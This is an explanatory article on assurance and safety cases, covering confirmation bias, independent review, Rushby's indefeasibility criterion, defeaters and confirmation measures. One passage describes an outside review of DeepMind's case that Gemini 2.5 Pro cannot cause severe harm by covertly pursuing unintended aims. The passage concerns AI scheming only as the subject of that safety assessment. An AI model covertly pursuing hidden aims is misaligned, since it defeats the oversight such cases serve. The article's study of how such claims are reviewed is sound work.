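# Independent Review and Adversarial Challenge of Assurance Cases

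## What an assurance case is and why outsiders review it

An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some critical property, such as safety, security or reliability. The property is most often safety, in which case engineers call the argument a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a series of British industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. British regulators in the defence, nuclear, rail and offshore oil sectors now expect a safety case before they approve a new system. AI developers, including Google DeepMind, have recently adopted the practice too.

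Under older regulation, a company mostly showed that its plant or vehicle was safe by following the regulator's rules. In lecture slides on safety cases, Kelly (2011) lists some weaknesses of that approach: the rules came without reasons, the evidence was scattered, and the argument was implicit, so a regulator could hardly judge whether anything was missing. When a regulator asks for a safety case, the developer has to explain why the system is safe, and the regulator has to decide whether to accept the explanation. Wilkinson, who worked for the British offshore regulator and helped to design the Australian one, writes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that both countries still use rules alongside safety cases for offshore oil.

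### Claims, argument and evidence

In a widely quoted definition, Defence Standard 00-56 (UK Ministry of Defence, 2007) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The limits on use and environment are part of the claim to be proved. Hawkins gives the example of an infusion pump whose makers argue that it is "adequately safe for routine use". Separate entries in the case specify which pump they mean, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately safe" means, which here is that the makers have reduced the risk of every hazard as far as is reasonably practicable. A hospital that uses the pump in some other way gets no assurance from the case.

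The computer scientist John Rushby treats "compelling" and "comprehensible" as subjective judgements. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) concentrates on "valid" and replaces it with the stricter "sound". Roughly, a case is sound if the argument holds together, the evidence is strong enough, and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion.

An assurance case has the same parts under any standard: claims, evidence and an argument. Claims are statements about the system and its surroundings that are either true or false. The top claim is the one the case is meant to establish, and subclaims support it. Evidence is a record of something people did or observed, such as test results. The argument connects the evidence to the claims in steps. A reasoning step derives a claim from subclaims, and an evidential step supports a claim directly with evidence.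 Authors often draw the case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves.

Rushby illustrates this with a deliberately trivial case for a piece of software. It has three steps.

| Kind of step | Starting point | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Test results, and a description of how engineers chose the tests and how much the tests covered | The software is adequately tested |
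| Evidential | Version records | The tested software is the deployed software |
| Reasoning | The two claims above | The software is correct |

The case fails without the version records, even though they look like a clerical detail. If a programmer changed the code after the last test, the results describe a different program, and further tests of the old version would not help. The strength of the testing evidence, by contrast, is a matter of degree. Tests only sample what a program can do, so somebody has to judge whether these tests, with this coverage, justify the word "adequately".

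Rushby wants every reasoning step to guarantee that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them is true. All the uncertainty is then in the evidential steps, where a reader can see and weigh it. Not everyone agrees that this is possible, and in many published treatments the subclaims need only strongly suggest the conclusion.

Even this tiny case lacks evidence that the engineers could tell a passed test from a failed one. Rushby notes that a real case would need evidence for the "oracle", the means by which testers judge the results. The claim that the oracle is faulty is a defeater, which is a claim that, if true, would remove the justification for some part of the case. The case is also limited because "correct" means only that the software does what its requirements specify. Another part of the argument has to address whether those requirements make the aircraft or the pump safe.

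### Confirmation bias and Leveson's charge

The engineers who ran the tests are best placed to notice the missing oracle, but they also have the most reason to think the tests went well. Bloomfield and Rushby (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020) define confirmation bias as the tendency to interpret information in a way that confirms or strengthens prior beliefs, and call it a natural concern for anyone building a case in support of a system. Even an honest team can lean slightly in the system's favour each time it chooses tests, describes their coverage and judges them adequate.

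*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, describes some closely related biases. Authors may scrutinise unwelcome evidence severely but accept welcome evidence with little scrutiny. After months or years of work on a case, they may also resist anything new. The guidance gives the hypothetical example of a system that fails more and more often in service while its authors continue to trust the analysis that predicted otherwise.

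Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, turned this worry into an objection to the whole method. Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that authors who presume a system is safe will look for support and tend to ignore whatever contradicts it. Leveson proposed reversing the task, so that certifying a system means "attempting to show that it is unsafe". In testimony on offshore drilling, published in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson described a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to bring it about.

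The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Nimrod XV230 was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a year or two after the military had outsourced the Nimrod's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, later told the nuclear industry in a speech that the safety case work had produced a lot of paper declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not", and had missed obvious risks (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The faults of the military regime included "prior assumptions of safety", and the inquiry proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

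The Nimrod disaster proves that a safety case can go badly wrong in the way Leveson feared, but it does not show how often that happens. Haddon-Cave drew a different lesson from it. Hawkins quotes the inquiry's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if the authors had prepared the case with proper skill and care. Wilkinson complains that Leveson relies too heavily on this one disaster, which Wilkinson attributes to a seriously flawed version of the method.

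Engineers also disagree about whether safety cases are more prone to confirmation bias than the alternatives. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin asked why civil aviation did not suffer from confirmation bias if it was such a big problem. In civil aviation, the US regulator lets approved engineers, many of them on a manufacturer's payroll, make findings on its behalf. In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin added that companies present the same material for the same equipment under both systems, and reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. This is one experienced engineer's impression. If it is right, it suggests that safety cases are not especially prone to confirmation bias, though both systems could still be subject to it.

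There is little disagreement that people who write safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case without it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins argue that some of the usual criticisms of the method rest on false premises, but they consider this one credible. All three work at York, where much of the method was developed.

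Defenders of safety cases dispute only the remedy. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group would rewrite the definition to require authors to set out a system's unsafe characteristics along with its safe ones; it fears that Leveson's reversal would replace a positive bias with a negative one. Hawkins wants developers to look for defeaters throughout the work, as do Bloomfield and Rushby. These are sensible habits, but they rely on people who hope to find no defeaters, so most defenders also call for outside reviewers. Wilkinson grants Leveson's point about bias and replies that this bias is why British and Australian offshore regulators put such emphasis on rigorous challenge. Andrew Rae, in a later message on the *NYTimes* thread (2014), held that safety cases increase the need for "strong adversarial review". Rushby considers vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points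 of view the most effective counterweight to bias.

If assurance cases need outside challenge to correct their authors' bias, as this concession implies, then the method is only as good as that challenge. Leveson had doubts about the challenge too. Rae reported Leveson's suggestion that a regulator who works from the developer's case may adopt the developer's way of thinking and give up the adversarial role.

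### Developer, reviewer and deciding authority

An assurance case involves three jobs, and the Nimrod safety case shows why it helps to keep them separate. Outsourcing brought in another company to write the case, which is a developer's job. Hiring a contractor to write a case does not provide a check on it.

The developer builds the system, gathers the evidence and writes the argument. The independent reviewer looks for what the developer overlooked. Hawkins mentions unstated assumptions, unsupported claims, and counter-evidence from elsewhere that the developer did not know about. The developer then has to answer the reviewer's findings or change the case, and sometimes the system. Hawkins considers reviewers independent if they took no active part in developing the case, even if they work in the same organisation. A stricter definition also requires that the reviewer not answer to the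 people who produced the case, which better addresses the worry about bias.

The deciding authority, which may be a regulator, a customer or, where no law requires outside approval, the developer's own management, accepts or refuses the case. Rushby admits that however much logic and probability engineers apply, the final decision to accept a case is "a purely human judgment". One body can do two of the jobs. An offshore regulator, for example, both challenges a safety case and decides whether to accept it. An outside team that reviews a published case may have no say in the decision.

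A reviewer examines the case rather than rebuilding it. In the small software example, the reviewer asks whether the described coverage justifies "adequately" and whether anyone could have altered the code without leaving a trace in the version records. Reviewers may still produce a lot of their own material. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a team of six reviewed DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To test DeepMind's argument, the team mapped its own routes to disaster and wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the developer's claims. If the team had repaired the argument instead, it would have become a co-author with reasons to favor the result.

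### Five premises

Practitioners already depend on review. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Review, often by peers, was among the most common ways the interviewees gained confidence, along with searching for defeaters and comparing the case against checklists. They distrusted numerical scores. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, but the findings fit the advice in the guidance.

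The reasoning behind this reliance seldom appears in full. It needs at least five premises:

1. There is a clear standard of soundness to review against.
2. Reviewers are independent and competent, and they have access to what they need.
3. They find the flaws that matter.
4. Their findings change the decision.
5. They can do all this at the size and speed required.

If all five premises hold, a case that has survived review deserves more trust than the developer's word alone. Each premise can hold partially, and a reviewer who finds half the serious flaws is still useful. But strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. For example, an excellent review that reaches the authority after the system has entered service protects nobody in the meantime. Results cannot take the place of these premises either. Habli and colleagues judge the evidence that safety cases improve safety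 to be poor, partly because the relevant accidents are rare and there are hardly any controlled comparisons. They recommend studying the mechanism by which safety cases are supposed to work, and review is a large part of that mechanism.

Each premise is open to doubt. On the standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group acknowledges that engineers have no universally agreed structure or notation for a case, and even a well-organised case may leave its central term undefined. DeepMind did not define "severe harm" when it argued that its model could not cause it, so the outside team had to supply a definition before it could begin.

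It is often hard for a reviewer to be both independent and competent, because the people who know a system best are the ones who built it. Kelly's slides call this a "knowledge imbalance" between developers and regulators. Those who write assurance cases can make the imbalance worse by assuming that the reviewer knows what they know. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a study of automated review, identifies this as a common difficulty. It also describes reviewers who must search hundreds of pages for the argument, which the trade calls industrial archaeology, and who may end up commenting on the presentation rather than the reasoning. Haddon-Cave found a similar problem in the military regime behind the Nimrod, where audits looked only at process. Even a thorough review of presentation or process can miss a flaw that causes an aircraft to crash.

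The timing of a review affects whether its findings change anything. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that outside reviewers typically get involved periodically and mostly towards the end, and Hawkins points out that by then the developer has made commitments that are slow and expensive to undo. The team that examined DeepMind's case could not determine whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model.

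Review is also labour-intensive because people still do most of it by hand. The six members of that team each spent about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total, reviewing a single published case that appears to cover one category of risk from one model.

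## Indefeasibility and how reviewers contest it

Under Rushby's standard of soundness, a case must meet three conditions. Its argument must be valid, meaning that the top claim follows from the premises. Its evidence must be weighty enough to cross the threshold for each claim it supports. Its justification must be indefeasible, meaning that the people who examined the case cannot think of any credible new information that would make them stop believing the top claim.

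These conditions guard against different faults. If the developer ran too few tests, the evidence falls short of its threshold. If the developer overlooked something, such as the version records in the small software example, the case fails on indefeasibility. Validity is the easiest condition to check, because software can confirm that the steps of an argument fit together. But no software can confirm that nothing is missing, so reviewers spend most of their effort looking for defeaters.

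### The stopped clock and the stolen book

Rushby takes the idea of indefeasibility from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Since Plato, philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Few accept that analysis now, because of a type of counterexample that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. Bertrand Russell had already described one in *Human Knowledge* (1948). In Rushby's telling, Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. The clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so her belief happens to be true. She also has a justification for it, because she looked at a clock, yet it seems wrong to say that she knows the time.

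An engineer would probably blame Alice's justification, since she never considered that the clock might be broken. Many philosophers agree, and have tried to save the old analysis by requiring a stronger justification. One widely accepted proposal is that the justification must have no defeaters. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief because, if she learned of it, she would have no reason to trust the reading, even though it happens to be correct.

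The case of Tom Grabit, which Rushby takes from the philosophers Lehrer and Paxson, shows that this proposal is too simple. A witness sees someone who looks just like Tom steal a library book, and concludes that Tom stole it. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother has dementia and claims that he is away on a trip and that his identical twin is in the library. In fact, Tom has no twin, and he did steal the book. The mother's claim is a defeater, because anyone who believed it would stop trusting the sighting, but her dementia defeats that defeater. Philosophers therefore require only that a belief have no *undefeated* defeaters. This seems to invite an endless regress, since whatever defeats a defeater may itself have a defeater.

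At this point Rushby stops following the philosophers' regress and drops the requirement of truth. Only an omniscient being could check directly whether "this aircraft is safe" is true, and such a being would not need an assurance case. The philosophers' puzzles also concern badly justified beliefs that are true by luck, which are no use to a regulator. An aircraft with a poor safety case may fly for thirty years without an accident, but the regulator who approved it was still guessing. Dropping truth leaves justification, which people can examine, but it also means that a case can pass every test of soundness and still have a false top claim.

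Indefeasibility also means something different in engineering than in philosophy. For philosophers, a belief is indefeasible if no undefeated defeater exists, whether or not anyone knows of one. Rushby adds that, "more realistically", the examiners cannot imagine any. On that reading, a case may be indefeasible to one team and defeasible to a better informed one. This makes the criterion weaker than its name suggests, but it gives outside reviewers a clear purpose, which is to imagine defeaters that the case's developers could not. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also use the criterion as a stopping rule, under which developers and reviewers can stop once they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

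### Why the reasoning has to be deductive

Rushby's requirement that subclaims guarantee the claim above them follows from this criterion. Logicians call a step with such a guarantee deductive. In an inductive step, the subclaims only make the claim above them likely, so it could be false even if they are all true. Some circumstance would have to explain that, and the statement that this circumstance holds is a defeater the case has not dealt with.

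Some deductive steps are easy to construct. For example, if a system must respond within 10 milliseconds and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, we can conclude that it meets the requirement, given an assumption about the time taken by the mechanism that connects them. A system's safety cannot be deduced from the safety of its parts in this way. Showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe is not enough to show that the aeroplane is safe.

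Arguments over hazards are harder. A hazard is a failure or other circumstance that could lead to harm, and a typical safety case lists the hazards, shows that the design eliminates or adequately reduces each one, and concludes that the system is safe. Engineers can list the components of a system with certainty because they chose them. They have no such certainty about hazards, and a single missing hazard can ruin the conclusion. Rushby's solution is to add a subclaim:

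*These are all the hazards, and the design deals with hazard 1, hazard 2 and so on to the last; therefore the system is safe.*

The step is now deductive, and the doubt has moved to the new subclaim, which needs its own evidence. That evidence comes from the hazard analysis, the systematic search that produced the list. A reviewer can ask which method the engineers used, how diligently they applied it and how well it has worked on earlier systems. Bloomfield and Rushby also want the subclaim to cover combinations of hazards, since a design may cope with two hazards separately but not together. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) therefore requires assurance to establish that the hazard analysis was complete and effective.

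Any inductive step becomes deductive if its author adds the subclaim "and nothing else matters", so the deductive form by itself proves very little. Rushby insists that adding it is "not a trick", because the new subclaim needs evidence like any other. In their earlier manifesto for this approach, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers mark an unfinished step with the subclaim "something missing here", which has no evidence behind it and so serves as a reminder that the step is incomplete.

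According to Rushby, Cassano et al. and Chechik et al. hold that assurance arguments can only be inductive because real systems are too complex and uncertain for deduction. Rushby rejects this view "emphatically", arguing that managing complexity and uncertainty is the whole point of an assurance case.

A related objection comes from the philosophy of science, where Carl Hempel argued that even scientific laws depend on an indefinite list of provisos. For example, a metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, but only if nothing rigid encases it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on. If physicists cannot complete such a list, engineers presumably cannot either. Rushby notes that other philosophers dispute Hempel's conclusion. He treats the difficulty as another version of the hazard problem and says the developer should state which assumptions the step needs and give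 evidence that they are sufficient.

The two sides are closer than Rushby's tone suggests. Evidence of a careful hazard analysis only makes it likely that the list of hazards is complete, so the whole route from evidence to top claim is as uncertain as it was before. Rushby accepts this, calling the conclusions of such arguments "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain. The two sides disagree about where to put the uncertainty. In an inductive argument, it can be in steps that no one has thought to question. Confining it to the evidence helps a reviewer considerably, even if it does not make the system any safer. The manifesto is also less strict than Rushby's own paper, since it allows inductive steps where they are "strictly necessary", provided the developer acknowledges the gap.

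### Kinds of defeater

A reviewer can attack a claim (a rebutting defeater), the step that leads to it (an undercutting defeater), or the material the step relies on (an undermining defeater). The philosopher John Pollock distinguished the first two, and later writers added the third. Rushby illustrates all three with the argument that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal.

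- A **rebutting** defeater contradicts a claim. A reviewer who owns a CD called "The Immortal James Brown" might object that not all men are mortal. The author can reply that Brown is dead, which defeats the defeater.
- An **undercutting** defeater casts doubt on whether a claim follows from what the author has offered in its support. The reviewer might refuse to accept that Socrates is mortal without evidence. The author could then define "mortal" as living no more than 200 years, and supply historical records of human lifespans.
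- An **undermining** defeater casts doubt on the evidence or subclaims themselves. The reviewer might question whether Socrates was a real man at all.

Usage varies, even among these authors. In their manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for evidence that is too weak or does not quite fit its claim. A reviewer should therefore say exactly what a challenge targets, whatever term they use for it.

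Another of Rushby's distinctions, between graduated and noetic defeat, matters more in practice. Graduated defeat is a matter of degree. For example, testing is always incomplete, but a developer can run more tests or add a different kind of evidence until the total is enough. Noetic defeat occurs when something wrong or missing destroys the whole basis of the evidence. If the oracle for judging the tests is faulty, running ten times as many tests makes the evidence no stronger. Indefeasibility requires developers to eliminate noetic defeaters, but only to keep graduated ones within acceptable limits.

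### What happens to a challenged claim

In an argument with hundreds of claims, it is easy to lose track of which ones a challenge affects. Assurance 2.0, the approach set out in Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto, has rules for tracking this. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) state them most fully in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. Every claim is classed as true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if its justification is incomplete or under challenge.

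1. An unresolved defeater, which nobody has investigated or whose investigation is unfinished, makes the claim it challenges unsupported.
2. A sustained defeater, which investigation has shown to be true, also makes the claim unsupported.
3. A refuted defeater, which investigation has shown to be false, has no effect. The claim regains the status it would have had without the challenge.
4. A reasoning step makes its conclusion true only if all its subclaims are true. If any subclaim is false or unsupported, the conclusion is unsupported.

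A sustained defeater does not usually make a claim false, because most defeaters question a claim without contradicting it. The exception is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, which is the negation of its target, so exactly one of the two is true.

"False" does not pass upward through a reasoning step because that would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. "If A, then B" does not imply that B is false when A is false. In the small software example, if someone did change the code after the last test, the developer's argument fails, but the changed program may still be correct, just as it really was two o'clock when Alice looked at the stopped clock.

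In the same example, a reviewer might attach the defeater "the oracle is faulty" to the testing step. The developer responds with an exact defeater, "the oracle is sound", and cites a thorough check of the oracle against the previous version of the system. The reviewer then asks whether the requirements have changed since that version, and they have, slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby use this detail in their manifesto and conclude that, without further information, the old check is worth nothing as evidence for the new system. So the developer has to recheck the oracle against the current requirements.

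| Stage of the dispute | "The oracle is faulty" | "The software is adequately tested" | "The software is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the challenge | Not yet raised | True | True |
| The reviewer raises the doubt | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The developer cites the old check | False | True | True |
| The reviewer points to the changed requirements | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
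| The new check finds the oracle sound | False | True | True |
| Or: the new check finds the oracle faulty | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The other subclaim, that the tested software is the deployed software, remains true, so nobody has to reopen the version records. If the oracle is faulty, the developer must repair it and repeat the tests. Those tests may reveal errors in the software, and the developer would then have to change the system as well as the assurance case. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping settled defeaters in the case as commentary, since later reviewers may well have the same doubts.

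The software tool that applies the rules does not interpret the claims, so people have to judge whether a defeater is relevant to its target. The tool also treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this default over a box for the reviewer to tick because a defeater, unlike a tick, records the reason for dissent. With this default, however, a case that survived a severe examination and a case that nobody read can both show "true" at the top, and only the record of refuted defeaters distinguishes them.

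### Doubts that remain

An indefeasible case may still contain doubts. Suppose engineers design a system to survive two simultaneous faults, and long experience suggests that this is enough. A third fault is always possible. The developer can investigate this defeater, find that it is real and decide to accept it, which makes it a residual doubt. According to the manifesto, a case is not indefeasible if it contains doubts that its authors do not know about or have never consciously addressed.

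The developer has to show that each residual doubt poses a small enough risk, where risk combines the likelihood of being wrong with the worst possible consequences. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby use four grades:

- **Significant:** a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern. The developer cannot accept it as residual and must eliminate or reduce it.
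- **Minor:** a single doubt falls below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. For example, a program that searches code for errors may leave some questions for people to settle, and people make mistakes. Ten such questions might be acceptable where a hundred would not.
- **Manageable:** a whole class of minor doubts is small enough, in number and combined severity, to stay below the threshold.
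- **Negligible:** even many doubts of the same kind stay below the threshold together. Warnings about programming style may be an example.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain when the developer submits the case for a decision. "Manageable" is a judgment about a group of minor doubts rather than a separate level of severity. An earlier report by the same authors describes the scheme as three levels "plus 1".

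That report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, also gives an upper limit on how much the accepted doubts can matter. If software has confirmed that the argument is valid, a claim can be false for only three reasons. A reasoning step may have a gap, the evidence may not establish what the developer says it does, or a step with no apparent gap may be wrong for this system. It follows that

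*P*(claim is false) ≤ *P*(gap in a step) + *P*(failure of evidence) + *P*(wrong step).

If experts put these at 1, 3 and 1 per cent, the probability that the claim is false is at most 5 per cent. The sum is conservative because it counts every fault as if it were certain to make the claim false. But Bloomfield and Rushby assume that the developer has correctly identified the residual doubts, and the sum leaves out any doubt that nobody thought of.

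Reviewers can also contest the grades, just as they can any other claim in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby say that, for now, experts should assess both the risks and the threshold as best they can. They admit that the consequences of some doubts are very hard to estimate. A developer under pressure to finish also has a motive to call a significant doubt minor.

### Unknown hazards, cost and nuisance doubts

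Critics object that indefeasibility is an impossible standard, since nobody can rule out "unknown unknowns", dangers that no one has thought of. Rushby replies that developers can build reasoning steps systematically and can give evidence about how they compiled any list that might be incomplete. Someone making a deductive argument must say, in Rushby's words, "this is where we make our stand", whereas someone making an inductive one can say that a claim holds under certain assumptions and that there may be others.

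This reply answers the charge that the standard is useless, because reviewers can tell a careful search from a careless one, and some disasters follow from careless ones. Rushby mentions the Fukushima nuclear accident, where the hazard assessment was inappropriate, as a failure that a well-structured and well-reviewed case ought to prevent. But the reply does not show that a careful search finds everything. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this in their 2022 report, where they write that an argument over hazards amounts to saying "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe".

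The reply is also weaker for new kinds of system, because evidence that a method of hazard analysis has worked before is most convincing when the new system resembles the old ones. Rushby says that assurance depends on being able to know and list the possibilities, which designers of conventional airliners can do because they make conservative choices. Listing them is much harder for a self-driving car on a busy freeway, or for software whose internal structure is opaque because it came from machine learning. Rushby hopes developers can preserve the method by gathering some of the evidence while such systems are running, but presents this as a topic for future research.

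A team might also spend a great deal of time investigating potential defeaters that turn out not to defeat the argument. Rushby answers that if a case is truly indefeasible, its developers can dismiss a new objection quickly, since they have already considered it and recorded their reasons. This is the least convincing of Rushby's replies, because the objection concerns the time needed to finish a case and the reply addresses only the effort of defending it afterward. The developer of a less critical system also can't save money by leaving out subclaims, because Rushby holds that removing or weakening them immediately makes the argument defeasible. Rushby allows savings only in the evidence, for example by running fewer tests.

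Bloomfield and Rushby have a better answer. They want experts to develop and check standard portions of argument once, for instance on what a certain type of testing can prove, so that developers can reuse them in many assurance cases. A reviewer would then only have to ask whether the standard argument suits the new system. This could considerably reduce the effort of review for familiar technology, but Bloomfield and Rushby describe a shared library of such arguments as a hope for the future.

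The last objection is that the criterion lets reviewers raise endless imaginary doubts. The status rules make this worse, because a single unresolved defeater, however silly, can leave the top claim unsupported. Rushby maintains that indefeasibility is a tool for excluding nuisance doubts. As a case nears completion, its authors can show that a proposed defeater has been raised before, that it is not a defeater, or that something already in the case defeats it.

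That is a good answer to a reviewer who repeats old doubts, but it helps less with a new, far-fetched doubt. Somebody still has to decide whether the doubt is credible, and the definition of indefeasibility leaves open who. If the developer decides, the bias that review is supposed to correct can affect the decision. Developers can also produce nuisance doubts themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that if people judge a case by the number of defeaters it has overcome, developers can inflate the number with trivial variations.

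A partial remedy is to make challengers explain their objections. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form where challengers state the reasons for a defeater, the part of the system and the conditions it applies to, and how serious it would be. They argue that a clear rationale prevents frivolous challenges and that a stated severity makes the process harder to game. A reviewer with a serious objection should find this form easy to fill in, and it would also give the developer a specific objection to refute.

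Rushby's replies on cost and on nuisance doubts share a weakness because both rely on a good record of the doubts already considered. After surveying 46 papers, Gohar and colleagues conclude that the documentation of defeaters is ad hoc and inconsistent, and often omits the reasons for accepting or dismissing a challenge. Their evidence comes mostly from the research literature, so it does not show how many actual projects keep poor records. Where records are poor, a new reviewer cannot tell an old doubt from a new one, and the developer has to argue the matter again. The form would preserve the reasons for accepting or dismissing each doubt, but Gohar and colleagues have so far reported only two case studies of their own and have not yet studied how reviewers use it.

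## Evidential thresholds and how reviewers contest them

A developer can answer every defeater that reviewers raise and still have too little evidence. Under Rushby's standard, the evidence for a claim has to reach a certain weight before the developer may use the claim as a premise.

Engineers have to weigh evidence because it can't prove the claims that matter. As Rushby points out, people can observe very few of those claims directly. They can't see that a program is correct, for example, only that it passed some tests, that a colleague read the code and found no errors, and that an analysis tool gave no warnings. Each observation makes correctness more likely, and together they make it more likely still, but all three could also be true of a faulty program.

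### Measured claims and useful claims

Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to draw conclusions from evidence in two stages. The first is a measured claim about the evidence itself, such as "the tests reached the required coverage". The second is a useful claim about what the evidence means for the system, such as "the software contains no unreachable code". People seldom argue about the measured claim, so a reviewer should concentrate on the step from it to the useful claim.

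During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Examiners had counted the bullet holes in planes that returned from combat.

| Section of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Rest of plane | 1.8 |

The Air Force wanted to know about survival, but the examiners had measured damage only on planes that had survived. Of the three named sections, the fuselage had the most holes, which showed that a plane could take more hits there than to the engine and still get home. Abraham Wald concluded that planes with heavy engine damage were not coming back. He advised putting the armour where the surviving planes had few bullet holes, rather than on the fuselage, which had seemed the best place for it.

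The counts were accurate, but counting more returning planes would only have made the wrong conclusion look better supported. A reviewer who sees a good service record can similarly ask whether some failures could be missing because the failure itself prevented them from being recorded.

### Weak evidence and worthless evidence

Reviewers can use Rushby's distinction between graduated and noetic defeat to decide what kind of answer to demand. A developer can fix a graduated weakness, such as too few tests, with more tests or with evidence that has different limits. For example, testing can examine interesting properties of a program but only on a limited number of runs, whereas static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, covers every possible run but only a few properties.

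More evidence of the same kind cannot cure a noetic defeat, such as a faulty test oracle or a mathematical proof from a tool that accepts false proofs. Weak evidence lowers confidence, but a flaw of this kind makes it "collapse", according to the slides of Rushby, in *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*

### Measures of weight

The obvious measure of support for a claim *C* is its probability given the evidence *E*, written *P*(*C* | *E*), but this also reflects what the assessor believed beforehand. An assessor who was 95 per cent sure of a claim before reading the test results may still be 95 per cent sure afterwards, in which case the results contributed nothing. Rushby adds in his slides that the earlier belief may reflect ignorance or prejudice.

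Confirmation measures try to isolate what the evidence contributes. Bloomfield and Rushby set out several in their 2022 report, including these, where ¬*C* means that the claim is false:

- **Keynes:** log [ *P*(*C* | *E*) / *P*(*C*) ]
- **Good:** log [ *P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | ¬*C*) ]
- **Kemeny and Oppenheim:** (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the first probability in Good's fraction and *b* is the second

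Keynes's measure compares belief in the claim after seeing the evidence with belief before. Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence should change the odds on the claim. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure uses the same two likelihoods but gives a score between −1 and 1. On all three measures, a positive score means the evidence supports the claim, zero means it is irrelevant, and a negative score means it counts against the claim.

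Rushby prefers to start from the likelihoods because people find it easier to judge how probable some test results are, given a fault, than how probable a fault is, given the results. This also helps review, because to estimate *P*(*E* | ¬*C*), a developer has to imagine that the system is faulty and ask whether the evidence would look any different. With an oracle that passes every program, it would look the same, so both likelihoods would be 1 and Good's measure would be zero however many tests the developer ran.

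### A dispute over one likelihood

Suppose the claim is that a program is correct, and the evidence is that it passed all its tests. The developer and the reviewer agree that a correct program would pass with probability 0.9, since a test can itself be wrong. The developer thinks a faulty program would pass only one time in ten. The reviewer has read the tests, noticed that they mostly cover easy cases, and thinks a faulty program would pass half the time. Both start from even odds that the program is correct. With logarithms in base 10, they get these results:

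| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| *P*(*E* given *C*) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| *P*(*E* given not *C*) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Good's measure | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Keynes's measure | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Belief that the program is correct | 90% | 64% |

The developer estimates that the evidence multiplies the odds by 9, from 1:1 to 9:1, while the reviewer estimates that it multiplies them by only 1.8. If the threshold is 0.8 on Good's measure, the evidence passes by the developer's estimate and fails by the reviewer's, even though they agree about the test results and the threshold. So a reviewer who says that evidence falls short of its threshold is often disputing how easily a faulty system could have produced it.

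In the same dispute, the two sides would barely disagree if they started out confident and compared only their final beliefs. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of the program beforehand would end up 99 per cent sure with the developer's likelihoods and 94 per cent sure with the reviewer's. The weakness of the tests is harder to see when the prior belief is this high, although the tests are no better than before.

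People who dislike inventing probabilities can have this argument in words. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a verbal scale on which "confident" stands for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5 and "surprised" for 0.1. If the developer would be surprised by a faulty program passing these tests but the reviewer would be neutral, they can discuss which kinds of fault the tests would miss.

Anyone setting a threshold also has to specify the measure. If an expert starts out neutral, the score on Keynes's measure can't exceed 0.30, even if the evidence removes all doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an expert who becomes confident, and they call the resulting score of 0.26 "rather lukewarm", although it is close to that maximum. The same change of mind scores 0.95 on Good's measure.

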